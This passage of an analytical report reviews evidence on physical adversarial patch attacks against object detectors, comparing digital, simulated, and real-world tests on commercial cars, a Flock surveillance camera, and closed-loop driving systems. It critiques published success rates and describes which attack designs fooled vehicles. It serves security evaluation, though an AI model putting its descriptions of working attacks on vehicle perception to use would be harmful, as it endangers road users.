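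Some of this agreement comes from easy comparisons, such as large patches against small ones. Ranking the six detectors separately for each patch size gives correlations of only 0.66 to 0.77, and the remaining errors could change which detector someone chooses. With the small patch, ordinary Faster R-CNN and adversarially trained YOLOF have nearly equal scores on the synthetic test, 73.1 and 73.4 percent, but on REAP-S the attack succeeded three times as often against Faster R-CNN as against YOLOF. The synthetic test also makes ordinary DINO look safer than adversarially trained YOLOF, and REAP-S reverses that order. A synthetic test can separate very weak detectors from very strong ones, but it's a poor basis for choosing between two that score within 20 points of each other.

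Both sides of that comparison are simulated. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used a real camera, but to test defenses instead of attacks. Its 540 phone photographs cover 30 types of patch, distances of up to 9 meters, and five levels of light. Defenses that did well in digital tests generally did well on the photographs too. The exception was PAD, which did well digitally but fell behind many other defenses on the photographs. It could find and remove the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches, which led to detection errors. A test that measured only how well a defense finds patches would not have revealed this problem.

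### Checking simulations against photographs

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) compared digital and physical results for appearing attacks. The team printed 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors report an object such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of the patches in public places, choosing their own distances and angles. For the digital test, the team inserted each patch into 15 ordinary photographs.

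The table shows how often each detector reported the intended object when tested with the patches made for it. Small patches fill less than 10 percent of the image.

| Detector | Digital, all sizes | Photographs, all sizes | Digital, small patches | Photographs, small patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

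Across all patch sizes, the physical rates are at most a third of the digital ones. But the digital patches filled 5 to 25 percent of the image, while those in the photographs typically filled about 2 percent. When the comparison includes only small patches, most of the drop disappears, and for Faster R-CNN the printed patches did better than the digital ones. The overall drop therefore reflects the choice of patch sizes at least as much as printing and photography. Even the small digital patches were usually larger than the photographed ones.

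Braunegg and colleagues also counted every time a detector reported any object at the patch's position. Even among small patches, this rate still fell from 80 to 41 percent for Faster R-CNN and from 53 to 14 percent for SSD. However, the detectors often labeled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts or frisbees. Without photographs of plain colored boards as a baseline, it is impossible to tell how many of the detections the adversarial patterns caused.

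Braunegg and colleagues write that the correlation between their digital and physical results would give an attacker "some confidence" in digital development. They tried each of three sets of patches on each of three detectors, for nine pairings. The rank correlation between the digital and physical results is about 0.80 for reports of any object and 0.65 for reports of the intended one. Some pairings ranked very differently in the two settings. Patches made for RetinaNet and tested on it had the second-highest digital rate for the intended object, at 39 percent, but a rate of only 3 percent in the photographs. Patches made for SSD caused Faster R-CNN to report the intended object in 8 percent of digital images and 14 percent of photographs, more than twice their 6 percent rate on SSD itself.

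REAP has had a more limited check. Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They then rendered the same patch onto each clean photograph and measured how far its corners and colors were from those of the real print. The perspective method placed the corners more accurately than simpler methods. The best lighting method had a typical color error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure may be too low, because the team used the same 44 pairs to choose the method and its settings.

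REAP does not report whether the rendered and printed patches succeeded equally often, so the check shows that its patches resemble real ones but not that its success rates are correct. REAP's lower rates are more plausible than the synthetic ones, but they also come from a simulation and don't prove what would happen on a road.

Yuan and Zhang did compare success rates. From ordinary photographs, they built a three-dimensional digital model of each of their seven scenes and attached the patch to the object's surface inside the model. They then rendered the model from the same camera positions as their photographs of the printed patch. Overall, the rendered patches succeeded in 45.96 percent of views, within a point of the printed ones. The results by distance and angle are a better test:

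| Distance | Angle | Printed | Rendered in 3D | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
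| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |

The 3D rendering's error averages about 6 percentage points over the eight rows, and the overlays' error averages about 19. Within 3 meters, the rendering was never off by more than about 5 points. Beyond 3 meters, it overstated the printed patch's success by 15 to 17 points, while the overlays understated it by 11 or 12. The researchers suggest that small errors in the model matter more when the object fills fewer pixels.

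This is the strongest evidence so far that a rendered test can give roughly the right rate. But it comes from short distances, and a car's camera usually has to detect a sign from much farther away. Yuan and Zhang then tested two detectors in 28 reconstructed driving scenes, where attacks weakened quickly as the viewpoint moved away from the one the patch was made for. They had no printed patches in those scenes to confirm the result.

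More checks of this kind would need physical tests that other teams can repeat. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes most existing physical tests as unsystematic and proposes a laboratory test with controlled lighting, life-size cardboard figures, and a digital screen that displays the patches. The screen makes it easy to swap patches without changing anything else, but it also means the test leaves out the effects of printing and the way paper reflects light.

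### Driving simulators

In a driving simulator the whole scene is simulated, so researchers can control all of it. Most patch studies use CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, traffic and weather. The largest comparison, *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), tested 23 published attacks and 48 detectors. In the main experiments, each attack appeared in the same 7,200 combinations of object, place, weather, distance and angle, alongside images with no attack and images with random patterns.

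Lian and colleagues measured success as the proportional fall in the share of objects detected. Some attacks on vehicle detection exceeded 70 percent, while others never reached 20 percent. Most attacks meant to hide people stayed below 20 percent. Many results differed from those in the original papers, which Lian and colleagues suggest is because they used newer detectors and more varied and difficult viewing conditions.

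The simulator's images are a third possible reason. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two widely used detectors performed worse on CARLA's images, which the paper attributes to differences between simulated and real data. If a detector already struggles with ordinary simulated cars, a weaker attack may be enough to make it miss one. *PADetBench* shows which attack did best under CARLA's conditions, but its main experiments include no photographs of printed attacks, so they can't show whether the lower rates are closer to real-world rates than the original ones.

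Even in a simulator, a patch may not be part of the scene. In *ALLUDE* (2026), Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues describe a common procedure in which the simulator draws a plain green area and separate software later pastes the patch over it. An error of a few pixels can change the patch's appearance from one frame to the next, and the patch doesn't respond properly to the scene's light. They argue that such tests overestimate how well attacks work. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* reports that an evaluation in GARD, a US military research program, scored only patches added this way. That paper's own tests rendered the patches inside CARLA instead.

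A patch placed inside the scene can still be lit unrealistically. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested patches on complete driving programs in CARLA. The simulator's daylight washed out the patches' colors, so the researchers turned off realistic lighting for the patches to focus on attack success. Given how much lighting mattered in REAP, the patches might have done worse with it on.

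Phute and colleagues built a newer system that renders the attack as part of the scene, and used it to test how well attacks work when the camera moves. They sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera path, attack method and detector. In 14 of the 100, the detector failed to find the object even without an attack. The attacks succeeded in 40 of the other 86. The success rate varied with the camera's path, from 78 percent with a fixed, raised camera to 20 percent with one that flew over the object.

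Weather had no statistically significant effect in that experiment, but the team had made a new attack for each combination, tailored to its weather. An attacker cannot repaint a car whenever the weather changes, so the team's second experiment tested fixed surface patterns on one car. It scored detection from 0, if the detector never found the car, to 1. With a fixed, raised camera, the best published pattern and the team's own pattern both scored 0 in all nine weather conditions. With three moving cameras, the published pattern scored between 0.49 and 0.59, and the team's pattern between 0.76 and 0.95. A test from the raised position alone would have rated both patterns as perfect, but from a second fixed position, in front of the car, they scored 0.20 and 0.33.

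The same experiment shows why tests need a randomly patterned object as a control, as well as an unaltered one. At night, the detector always found the ordinary car but never found one covered in a random pattern. A published attack also reduced detection to 0 at night, so it did no better than the random pattern. *CARLA GeAR* (2024), a tool for generating test images in CARLA, makes the random control easy to include. Its datasets, hosted by Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy, show the same scenes with an adversarial patch, a random patch and no patch.

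None of these simulator studies reports a matched comparison with printed attacks. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that could produce one. It connects CARLA to two laboratory robots and five commercial car models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Xiaomi SU7, so that researchers can move from simulated to physical tests. The paper is a short demonstration and gives no success rates for either the simulator or the vehicles. Paired results from the same attacks on both would show how well the simulator predicts a real car's response.

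## Tests on commercial vehicles and deployed cameras

Outsiders usually test the perception software in a commercial car by putting an altered sign in front of it and watching the dashboard. Earlier studies of sign attacks had tried this on at most one car model. Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks on four recent models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

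### Four cars on a rooftop

The four models come from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the affected companies not to reveal which four they tested. They call them C1 to C4. C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both.

The team chose these three attacks because they were the only published hiding attacks on signs that had transferred to unfamiliar models in physical tests. RP2, from 2018, extends the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues from classifiers to detectors. The other two are SIB, from 2019, and FTE, from 2022. The team made each attack with two source models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, producing 12 altered signs. Each car faced only the kinds of sign it could recognize,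 which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model. The team ran each combination three times.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with a light meter to keep the lighting similar. Each car started about 50 meters from the sign, too far away to detect even an ordinary one, and approached at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. No map could have listed these temporary signs, so the cars had to rely on what they detected.

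The researchers scored each whole approach instead of each frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign. They used the later point for speed limit signs because all three cars that recognize speed limits wait until then to display the new limit. The cars displayed the ordinary signs correctly in all 15 runs without an attack.

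Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent when their attacks transferred to other models.

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from C2, a car from one of the best-selling brands in the United States. One used SIB, made with YOLOv5, and the other used RP2, made with Faster R-CNN. The RP2 paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9 percent, the lowest of the three, yet this version worked every time. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 percent, and its paper had also reported success on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all 30 of its runs. A manufacturer that used the published rates to set priorities would have focused on the wrong attack, and RP2's low rate would have falsely reassured C2's maker. The team reported both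 successful attacks to that company.

The gap between 51.6 and 6.67 percent overstates how much the attacks weakened. Papers on sign attacks generally average over frames, while the car tests required the attack to last for a whole approach. The 6.67 percent also includes 18 combinations with speed limit signs, where no attack worked. The rate for stop signs alone was 2 in 12, or 16.7 percent, and for stop signs on C2 it was 2 in 6.

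### Were these the same attacks?

None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original researchers. To check their versions, they repeated each paper's test at the same distances, on the model used to make the attack. In a separate outdoor experiment with printed stop signs, they measured how well their versions transferred to six academic detectors. The table compares these rates with the published ones and adds the results on the cars.

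| Attack | Source model, published | Source model, rebuilt | Transfer, published | Transfer, rebuilt | Successful runs on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 42.6% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 38.9% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0 of 30 |

On the source models, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better, so poor copying doesn't obviously explain the failures on cars. However, this check covers only attacks on a known model. In the transfer experiment, the order of the three attacks reversed, with RP2 first and FTE last. This suggests that a transfer rate depends heavily on which models a team tests, and that RP2's success on C2 is less strange than it seems from the published 18.9 percent. The reversal doesn't show that the published rates were wrong, because the target models and conditions differed from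 those in the original papers.

The rebuilt FTE attack was also less effective than its 98.7 percent figure suggests. The team tested it at every distance from 0 to 30 meters against the model it was made with, and it succeeded in an average of 47.5 percent of frames, but only 3.1 percent between 15 and 20 meters. A car driving toward the sign has to pass through that range, where it would have a good chance of detecting the sign.

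The car tests did not include a plain sticker of the same size, which would have shown whether covering part of the sign was enough to hide it. The other altered stop signs partly make up for this, because C2 displayed the stop sign in all 12 runs with the four unsuccessful designs, which also changed the sign's appearance. If C2's six misses had been spread at random over the 18 runs with altered stop signs, all six would have fallen on just two designs only about once in 1,200 times, so the misses evidently depended on the design.

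The paper describes its results as generalizable to at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This is generous because the figure is the combined market share of all five brands on the list, including the one the team did not test. The claim also depends on every model a brand sells having the same recognition system as the tested car.

### How much three runs can establish

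Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination, because all three runs gave the same result. But an upper limit on the success rate doesn't require any variation. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of three failures is (1 − *p*)³. That chance falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

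Zero successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63 percent, at one-sided 95 percent confidence. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight. By the same calculation, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 37 percent, so the "100 percent" for the two successful attacks is also imprecise.

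The failures are more informative when combined. FTE's 30 failures limit its average success rate across its ten combinations to about 9.5 percent. C1, C3 and C4 each resisted every attack in 18 runs, which limits the average success rate on each car to about 15 percent. But FTE could still succeed 63 percent of the time in one combination and never in the other nine, because its average would then be only 6.3 percent.

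The calculations also treat the runs as independent draws from the conditions of interest, but all three runs of a combination used the same car in similar sunlight. If an attack failed because of the strong afternoon light, more runs in that light would tighten the limit only for that light. The results don't show how the same signs would do at dusk, in rain or under headlights.

The researchers defend their three runs because each approach gave the car several chances to detect the sign, and the outcome never varied. This is a good argument for the two successes, since C2 had to miss the sign throughout the approach in all three runs. It is weaker for the failures, because a single detection defeats a hiding attack. An attack that hid the sign for most of the approach would get the same score as one that had no effect. With speed limit signs, an observer could not have told these two cases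 apart, because the dashboard shows nothing until the car is passing the sign.

The team stopped at three runs per sign because someone had to drive each car past the sign, circle back and change the sign by hand. Three runs with each of 14 signs, two ordinary and 12 altered, would take more than two hours for one car. The team estimated that 30 runs each would take at least 10 hours, during which the light would change completely. An indoor track would keep the light constant but might not reproduce outdoor conditions. Three runs still improved on the two earlier papers that had tested sign attacks on a commercial car, which tried each attack once.

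### Signs remembered after they disappear

The low success rate led Wang and colleagues to study how the cars handle a sign after detecting it. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. If a car still had a speed limit sign in memory, the limit would appear on the dashboard as the car passed that place. If it still had a stop sign in memory, the symbol would stay on the dashboard until the car passed.

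Three of the four cars, C2, C3 and C4, kept the sign in memory even after 60 seconds, the longest wait in the experiment. C1 did not keep it in any of its 18 runs. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a lost object for no more than about three seconds. The researchers discovered spatial memorization because the three cars kept the sign for so much longer.

One second of visibility was enough for a vehicle to store a sign in memory, so a brief clear view can defeat a hiding attack. The researchers then built formulas that convert frame-by-frame success rates into success rates for a vehicle's whole approach to a sign.

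Spatial memory may explain much of the difference between academic models and commercial cars, but it can't explain the differences among these four cars. C1 had no spatial memory and resisted all six altered stop signs, while C2 had it and was the only car the attacks fooled. The scoring may have helped C1, since even displaying the sign briefly before passing it would seem to count as a failed attack. The cars' detectors must also differ in ways outsiders can't see. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune their systems to avoid false alarms, adjust them separately for each type of sign, or keep older network designs in use for years, but they couldn't test these explanations.

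The slow approach probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, about six times as long as a car at 30 mph, so it has more time to get the one clear view it needs. Higher speed would also add motion blur and vibration, which could disrupt the attack pattern or make the sign itself harder to detect. Without tests at road speed, it is hard to know how large either effect would be.

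The team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. Spatial memory helps appearing attacks, so the 6.67 percent figure does not indicate how often these cars would display a false sign.

### Earlier demonstrations on single vehicles

Researchers had fooled commercial cars before, but they usually showed only that an attack was possible and didn't measure how often it worked. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests by Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, on a Tesla running software version 2018.6.1. The team had already broken into the car's driving computer, so it could feed images directly to its neural networks and read their output.

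Tencent Keen Security Lab tested a network that turns on a car's windshield wipers when it detects rain in the camera image. The researchers altered an image file in ways that people could barely see, which raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82 and started the wipers. They could not reproduce that alteration in front of a real camera, but they eventually turned the wipers on by displaying a different image on a television. The first attack's failure outside the image file therefore did not mean the network was safe from physical attacks.

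The lab also tested how the car recognizes lane markings. It could hide a lane line only with physical patches so conspicuous that it expected a driver to notice them, and it concluded that this part of the system was robust. Making the car detect a false lane was easier. Small stickers on the road at an intersection made a Tesla in automatic steering mode head into the oncoming lane. This resembles the later finding that sign memory favors attacks that make a false sign appear, but the lab's explanation was different. It suspected that hiding a lane was hard because Tesla had trained the network on many examples of broken and covered lines.

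Tesla replied that a television in front of the windshield was not a real-world situation, and that a driver could override the steering at any time. The first objection is reasonable. The second is about whether the error would cause harm, not whether the car made it. The lab's report gives no success rate for the lane test, so it shows that the attack can work but not that it works reliably.

The security company McAfee described a similar demonstration on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). An altered speed limit sign led a Tesla to start accelerating by 50 mph (MIT Technology Review, *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*). Fortune (2020) reported that the tests used a 2016 Model S and Model X with cameras supplied by Mobileye. The researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely,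 and McAfee did not consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists.

McAfee's result no longer applied to the newest products when it was published. Fortune reported that Mobileye's latest camera system did not show the same vulnerability, and that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016. Older cameras can stay on the road for years, so the result still mattered for cars that had them. But headlines about "a Tesla" described a result for one generation of one supplier's camera. A test of a commercial system should therefore identify the hardware and software version, which the anonymous results for C1 to C4 only partly do.

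The lack of repeated trials limits all such demonstrations. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent, by the same calculation as for the three-run tests. Researchers are also more likely to publish an attack that worked than one that didn't. FTE, for example, worked on one unnamed car but on none of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

### The wrapped Toyota and the Flock camera

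The most prominent recent claim is that a Flock Safety surveillance camera recorded a patterned car but its software did not classify it as a car. Flock sells roadside cameras that read license plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and color. In August 2026, the cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

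Swearingen had developed the patterns mainly on a computer, with 31.7 million digital tests according to Fast Company Middle East (2026). Swearingen said the resulting patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection programs tested, some of which TechSpot describes as software used in systems associated with Flock. There was much less evidence from the camera itself. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, published that August, noted that the demonstration was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

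The pattern seemed less effective in the video, as described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (September 2026). The camera's software detected the unwrapped car with more than 90 percent confidence. Swearingen said the camera would not save a photograph if confidence fell below 75 percent. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered its body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

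The video therefore supports only the claim that a Flock camera failed to register one small car with both its body and windows covered, which is narrower than the claim in the August headlines. The article doesn't give the camera model, the software version, or the number of passes in each condition. The 75 percent threshold comes from Swearingen, not Flock.

The test also doesn't show that the pattern caused the failure. Covering the windows removes one of the features that make a car look like a car, so plain vinyl over the same surfaces might have caused the same failure. In the simulated night scenes by Phute and colleagues, a random pattern hid a car as completely as a published attack did. Donut Media could have checked this by wrapping the Yaris, including its windows, in a single color.

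Swearingen ran millions of digital tests to produce patterns that reportedly defeated every program Swearingen tried, but the pattern on the car's body alone did not stop the real camera from detecting the car. Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras also use details such as the wheels and the car's heat signature. If so, digital tests on ordinary images left out some of the information the camera relies on, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the omission.

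### Attacks outside research

Researchers staged the vehicle tests, and a privacy project staged the Flock camera test. It is harder to establish whether anyone has used such an attack against an unsuspecting driver, and there seems to be no public count of attempts. In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in the lab's report. This is relevant evidence because Tesla had access to customer complaints and vehicle data. But Tesla also had an interest in the answer, and its statement covers only the attacks in that report, up to 2019. A driver whose car missed a sign might also have blamed an ordinary error and never reported it.

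Incident databases are limited in a different way, because they include only problems that someone noticed and described publicly. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025), reports that Flock had left live video and camera controls open to the internet without a password. A search by company name could return this entry even though it provides no evidence about physical adversarial attacks. Reading each entry would remove such false matches, but it would not recover attacks that journalists never heard about.

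Regulators' crash records can also miss these attacks. If a car misses an altered stop sign but crosses an empty junction, there is no crash to report. If there is a crash, investigators still have to notice the sticker and suspect that it affected the camera. To confirm this, they would need to test the altered sign and an ordinary one under similar conditions, using the same hardware and software version as the car. Otherwise they could easily blame driver inattention or an ordinary detection error.

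Hiding attacks on surveillance cameras may leave even less evidence. If a camera saves a photograph only when it detects a vehicle, a successful attack produces no photograph. The operator would need a second camera or a human witness to learn that the vehicle had passed.

A year without reported attacks can prove little, as an invented example shows. Suppose one attack in 20 causes a visible incident, and investigators identify and report the altered object in one out of ten such incidents. Only one attack in 200 would then be reported. At the 95 percent confidence level used in the three-run calculation, a year with no reports would be compatible with as many as 600 attacks. If investigators identified and reported every attack, the limit would be just under three.

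The absence of reported attacks is better evidence against frequent, destructive attacks than against occasional or harmless ones. A sticker often stays on the sign after a crash, and a series of crashes at one junction would attract attention. Even a complete record with no incidents would not show how often attacks succeed, because it would look the same whether attacks usually failed or nobody had tried one.

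## From misread frames to a wrong driving decision

There is no usable record of attacks on the road, so the closest substitute is to test how a whole vehicle, real or simulated, responds to an altered sign. Researchers call this closed-loop testing because each driving command moves the vehicle and so changes what its camera records next. A frame-by-frame test counts every frame equally, but a car approaching a stop sign may need to detect it in only a few frames, as long as it does so early enough to brake.

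The tracker accounts for part of the difference. It typically starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after a set number of consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues list settings of four detections and six misses for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and four detections and 40 misses for a tracker from a research paper. If an attack hides a sign in 90 percent of frames, independently in each frame, it has a 53 percent chance of hiding the sign in six given frames in a row and a 1.5 percent chance of hiding it in 40.

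*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) argued early that an attack must also get past the tracker. If a tracker keeps a lost object for 60 frames, or two seconds of video, the paper calculates that an attack on the detector needs a success rate above 98.3 percent (59 frames in 60). Even at 98.3 percent, the attack would have only a 36 percent chance of hiding the object for 60 frames in a row, if frames fail independently. However, trackers can also make an attack easier. In the same study, an attack aimed at the tracker needed to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames on average.

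### A filmed sign and a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues were the first to measure how often stop-sign attacks that succeed on individual frames lead to a traffic violation. They printed full-size signs carrying published attacks, placed them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 to 4 meters. They divided the approach into nine distance ranges and ran the video through four detectors, using at least 400 frames for each detection rate.

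The team then drove a simulated car toward a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph. Whenever the simulator reported a visible sign, the car's software kept or discarded that detection at random, at the rate measured on film for that distance. The software never processed an image of the attack. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a set of controllers. The team ran each combination ten times from different starting positions.

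Frame-level attack success ranged from 5.2 to 71.2 percent across the five pairings of attack and detector. At speeds where the car stopped reliably without an attack, no attack made it cross the stop line. The tracker had always registered the sign before the car came too close to stop. In one pairing, for example, YOLOv3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4 percent of frames at 15 to 20 meters, just outside the braking distance at 30 mph.

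Using filmed detection rates avoids having to draw a patch realistically in a simulator. But the method discards each detection independently, whereas real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames. A tracker drops a sign after many consecutive misses, so the simulation may understate the number of violations. Ten runs are also few for a simulator. By the calculation used for the commercial cars, ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26 percent.

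### Where the 71.2 percent comes from

The contrast between 71.2 percent and zero has become a standard argument for testing whole systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites it as a main reason to run closed-loop tests on hardware. The argument is sound, but 71.2 percent is a poor measure of what the attack did.

It comes from the tests with YOLOv2 and is the plain average of the miss rates in the nine distance ranges. The paper gives detection rates for the ordinary sign too, which makes a comparison possible:

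| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

The 66.4 percent is this report's own calculation from the paper's detection rates, using the same averaging method that produces 71.2 percent. By this measure, the attack added fewer than five percentage points to the miss rate, and more than half of the 71.2 comes from five ranges in which the detector found no ordinary signs. The average also gives the single meter from 4 to 5 meters as much weight as each five-meter range. Weighting each range by its length gives 72.9 percent for the ordinary sign and 74.1 percent for the altered one, a difference of just over one percentage point.

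Within 20 meters, where the detector did find ordinary signs, the attack raised the average miss rate from 24 to 35 percent. All of that increase came from the last 10 meters; between 10 and 20 meters, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. A car at 25 mph needs roughly 10 meters to stop, so the attack took effect when the car should already have been braking.

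YOLOv2's short range also limits the system-level result. The paper's later comparison of attacks includes only speeds at which the car never ran an ordinary sign, and for YOLOv2 it gives a result only at 25 mph. This implies that the car sometimes ran ordinary signs at 30 and 35 mph. The study found a gap between frame errors and violations, but for YOLOv2 the drop from 71.2 percent to zero greatly exaggerates it.

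### Attacks that took the whole system into account

Wang, Luo and colleagues also used the same filming and simulation to test new versions of the attacks that took the whole driving system into account. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, from zero. The table shows the results for each detector. A dash marks a speed that the researchers left out of the comparison.

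| Detector | Frame success, original | Frame success, new version | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The attack reached the 10 percent violation rate for YOLOv5 only after a further revision. Without that revision, there were no violations at 25 mph. Each violation rate is based on ten runs.

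Frame-level success rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, while the violation rate started at zero and reached 100 percent in three cases. The new attack on YOLOv3 fooled the detector in 70.4 percent of frames, almost the same share as the original attack on YOLOv2, but it caused violations in 40 percent of runs at 25 mph, while the original caused none. A tester therefore could not have used the frame-level rate to predict which of the two attacks would make a car run the sign.

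One of the original attacks also caused violations when the team retested it against YOLOv5 at 35 mph. Across three tracker settings and two braking strengths, it caused violations in 18 percent of runs on average, all of them with gentle braking (3.4 meters per second squared) rather than hard braking (6 meters per second squared). A car at 35 mph needs about 36 meters to stop at the gentler rate and about 20 at the harder one, so a car that brakes gently has to detect the sign much sooner. The stopping distances in the main experiment match hard braking, so its result of zero violations may not hold for a car that brakes as gently as most passengers would prefer.

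In the pedestrian tests, a published T-shirt pattern, which the team used unchanged, led to collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs. The rate ranged from zero with the two newer detectors at 25 mph to 100 percent with YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. The researchers added the pattern digitally to real video, and the results table has no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions might have happened anyway. Still, the claim that earlier attacks have no system-level effect applies only to stop signs, and only with the main experiment's settings.

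### A sign the car remembers

After finding spatial memory in three of the four commercial cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues built a model of how it changes an attack's success rate. They divide a car's approach to a sign into *m* segments, each just long enough for the car to detect the sign and store it. In the simplest version, the attack has the same chance of success, *x*, in every segment.

A hiding attack has to succeed in all *m* segments, and an appearing attack in at least one:

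hiding success for the whole approach = *x*ᵐ

appearing success for the whole approach = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 3, the hiding attack succeeds in 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, of approaches. The appearing attack fails only if it fails all three times, so it succeeds in 87.5 percent. A frame-by-frame test would score both attacks at 50 percent.

The number of segments is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, divided by the distance the car travels in the time it needs to store a sign. Driving faster leaves fewer segments, which makes a hiding attack more likely to succeed and an appearing attack less likely to. The researchers consider two to five segments realistic at normal speeds. That range assumes a car needs one second to store a sign, the shortest time in the parked-car experiment. If a car needs less time, there are more segments and the two rates differ more.

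The paper describes the gap between the hiding and appearing success rates as 93.8 percentage points or more, which is misleading as a general statement. With five segments, the gap is at most 93.8 points, and only at *x* = 0.5. At *x* = 0.9, hiding succeeds 59 percent of the time and appearing succeeds almost always, so the gap is 41 points. With two segments the gap never exceeds 50 points, and with any number of segments it is zero if the attack always succeeds or always fails.

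A more general version of the model handles success rates that change with distance by multiplying the rates of the separate segments. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied it to their outdoor tests of the three rebuilt hiding attacks, each on the detector it was made with. Applying it reduced the average frame-level rate from 56.8 to 6.6 percent for RP2, from 87.1 to 45.1 for SIB and from 47.5 to 5.2 for FTE. The lower figures are averages over three speeds and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, because outsiders don't know how quickly a real car stores a sign. For RP2, the model gives roughly 20 percent at the highest speed and longest storage time and practically zero at the shortest storage time, so the 6.6 percent average isn't an estimate for any one car.

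Accounting for memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. The SIB paper proposed both a hiding and an appearing attack, and in white-box tests the hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames. With memory included, the hiding attack succeeds 45.1 percent of the time and the appearing attack 87.6 percent. On unfamiliar models, the rates are 12.4 and 64.2 percent.

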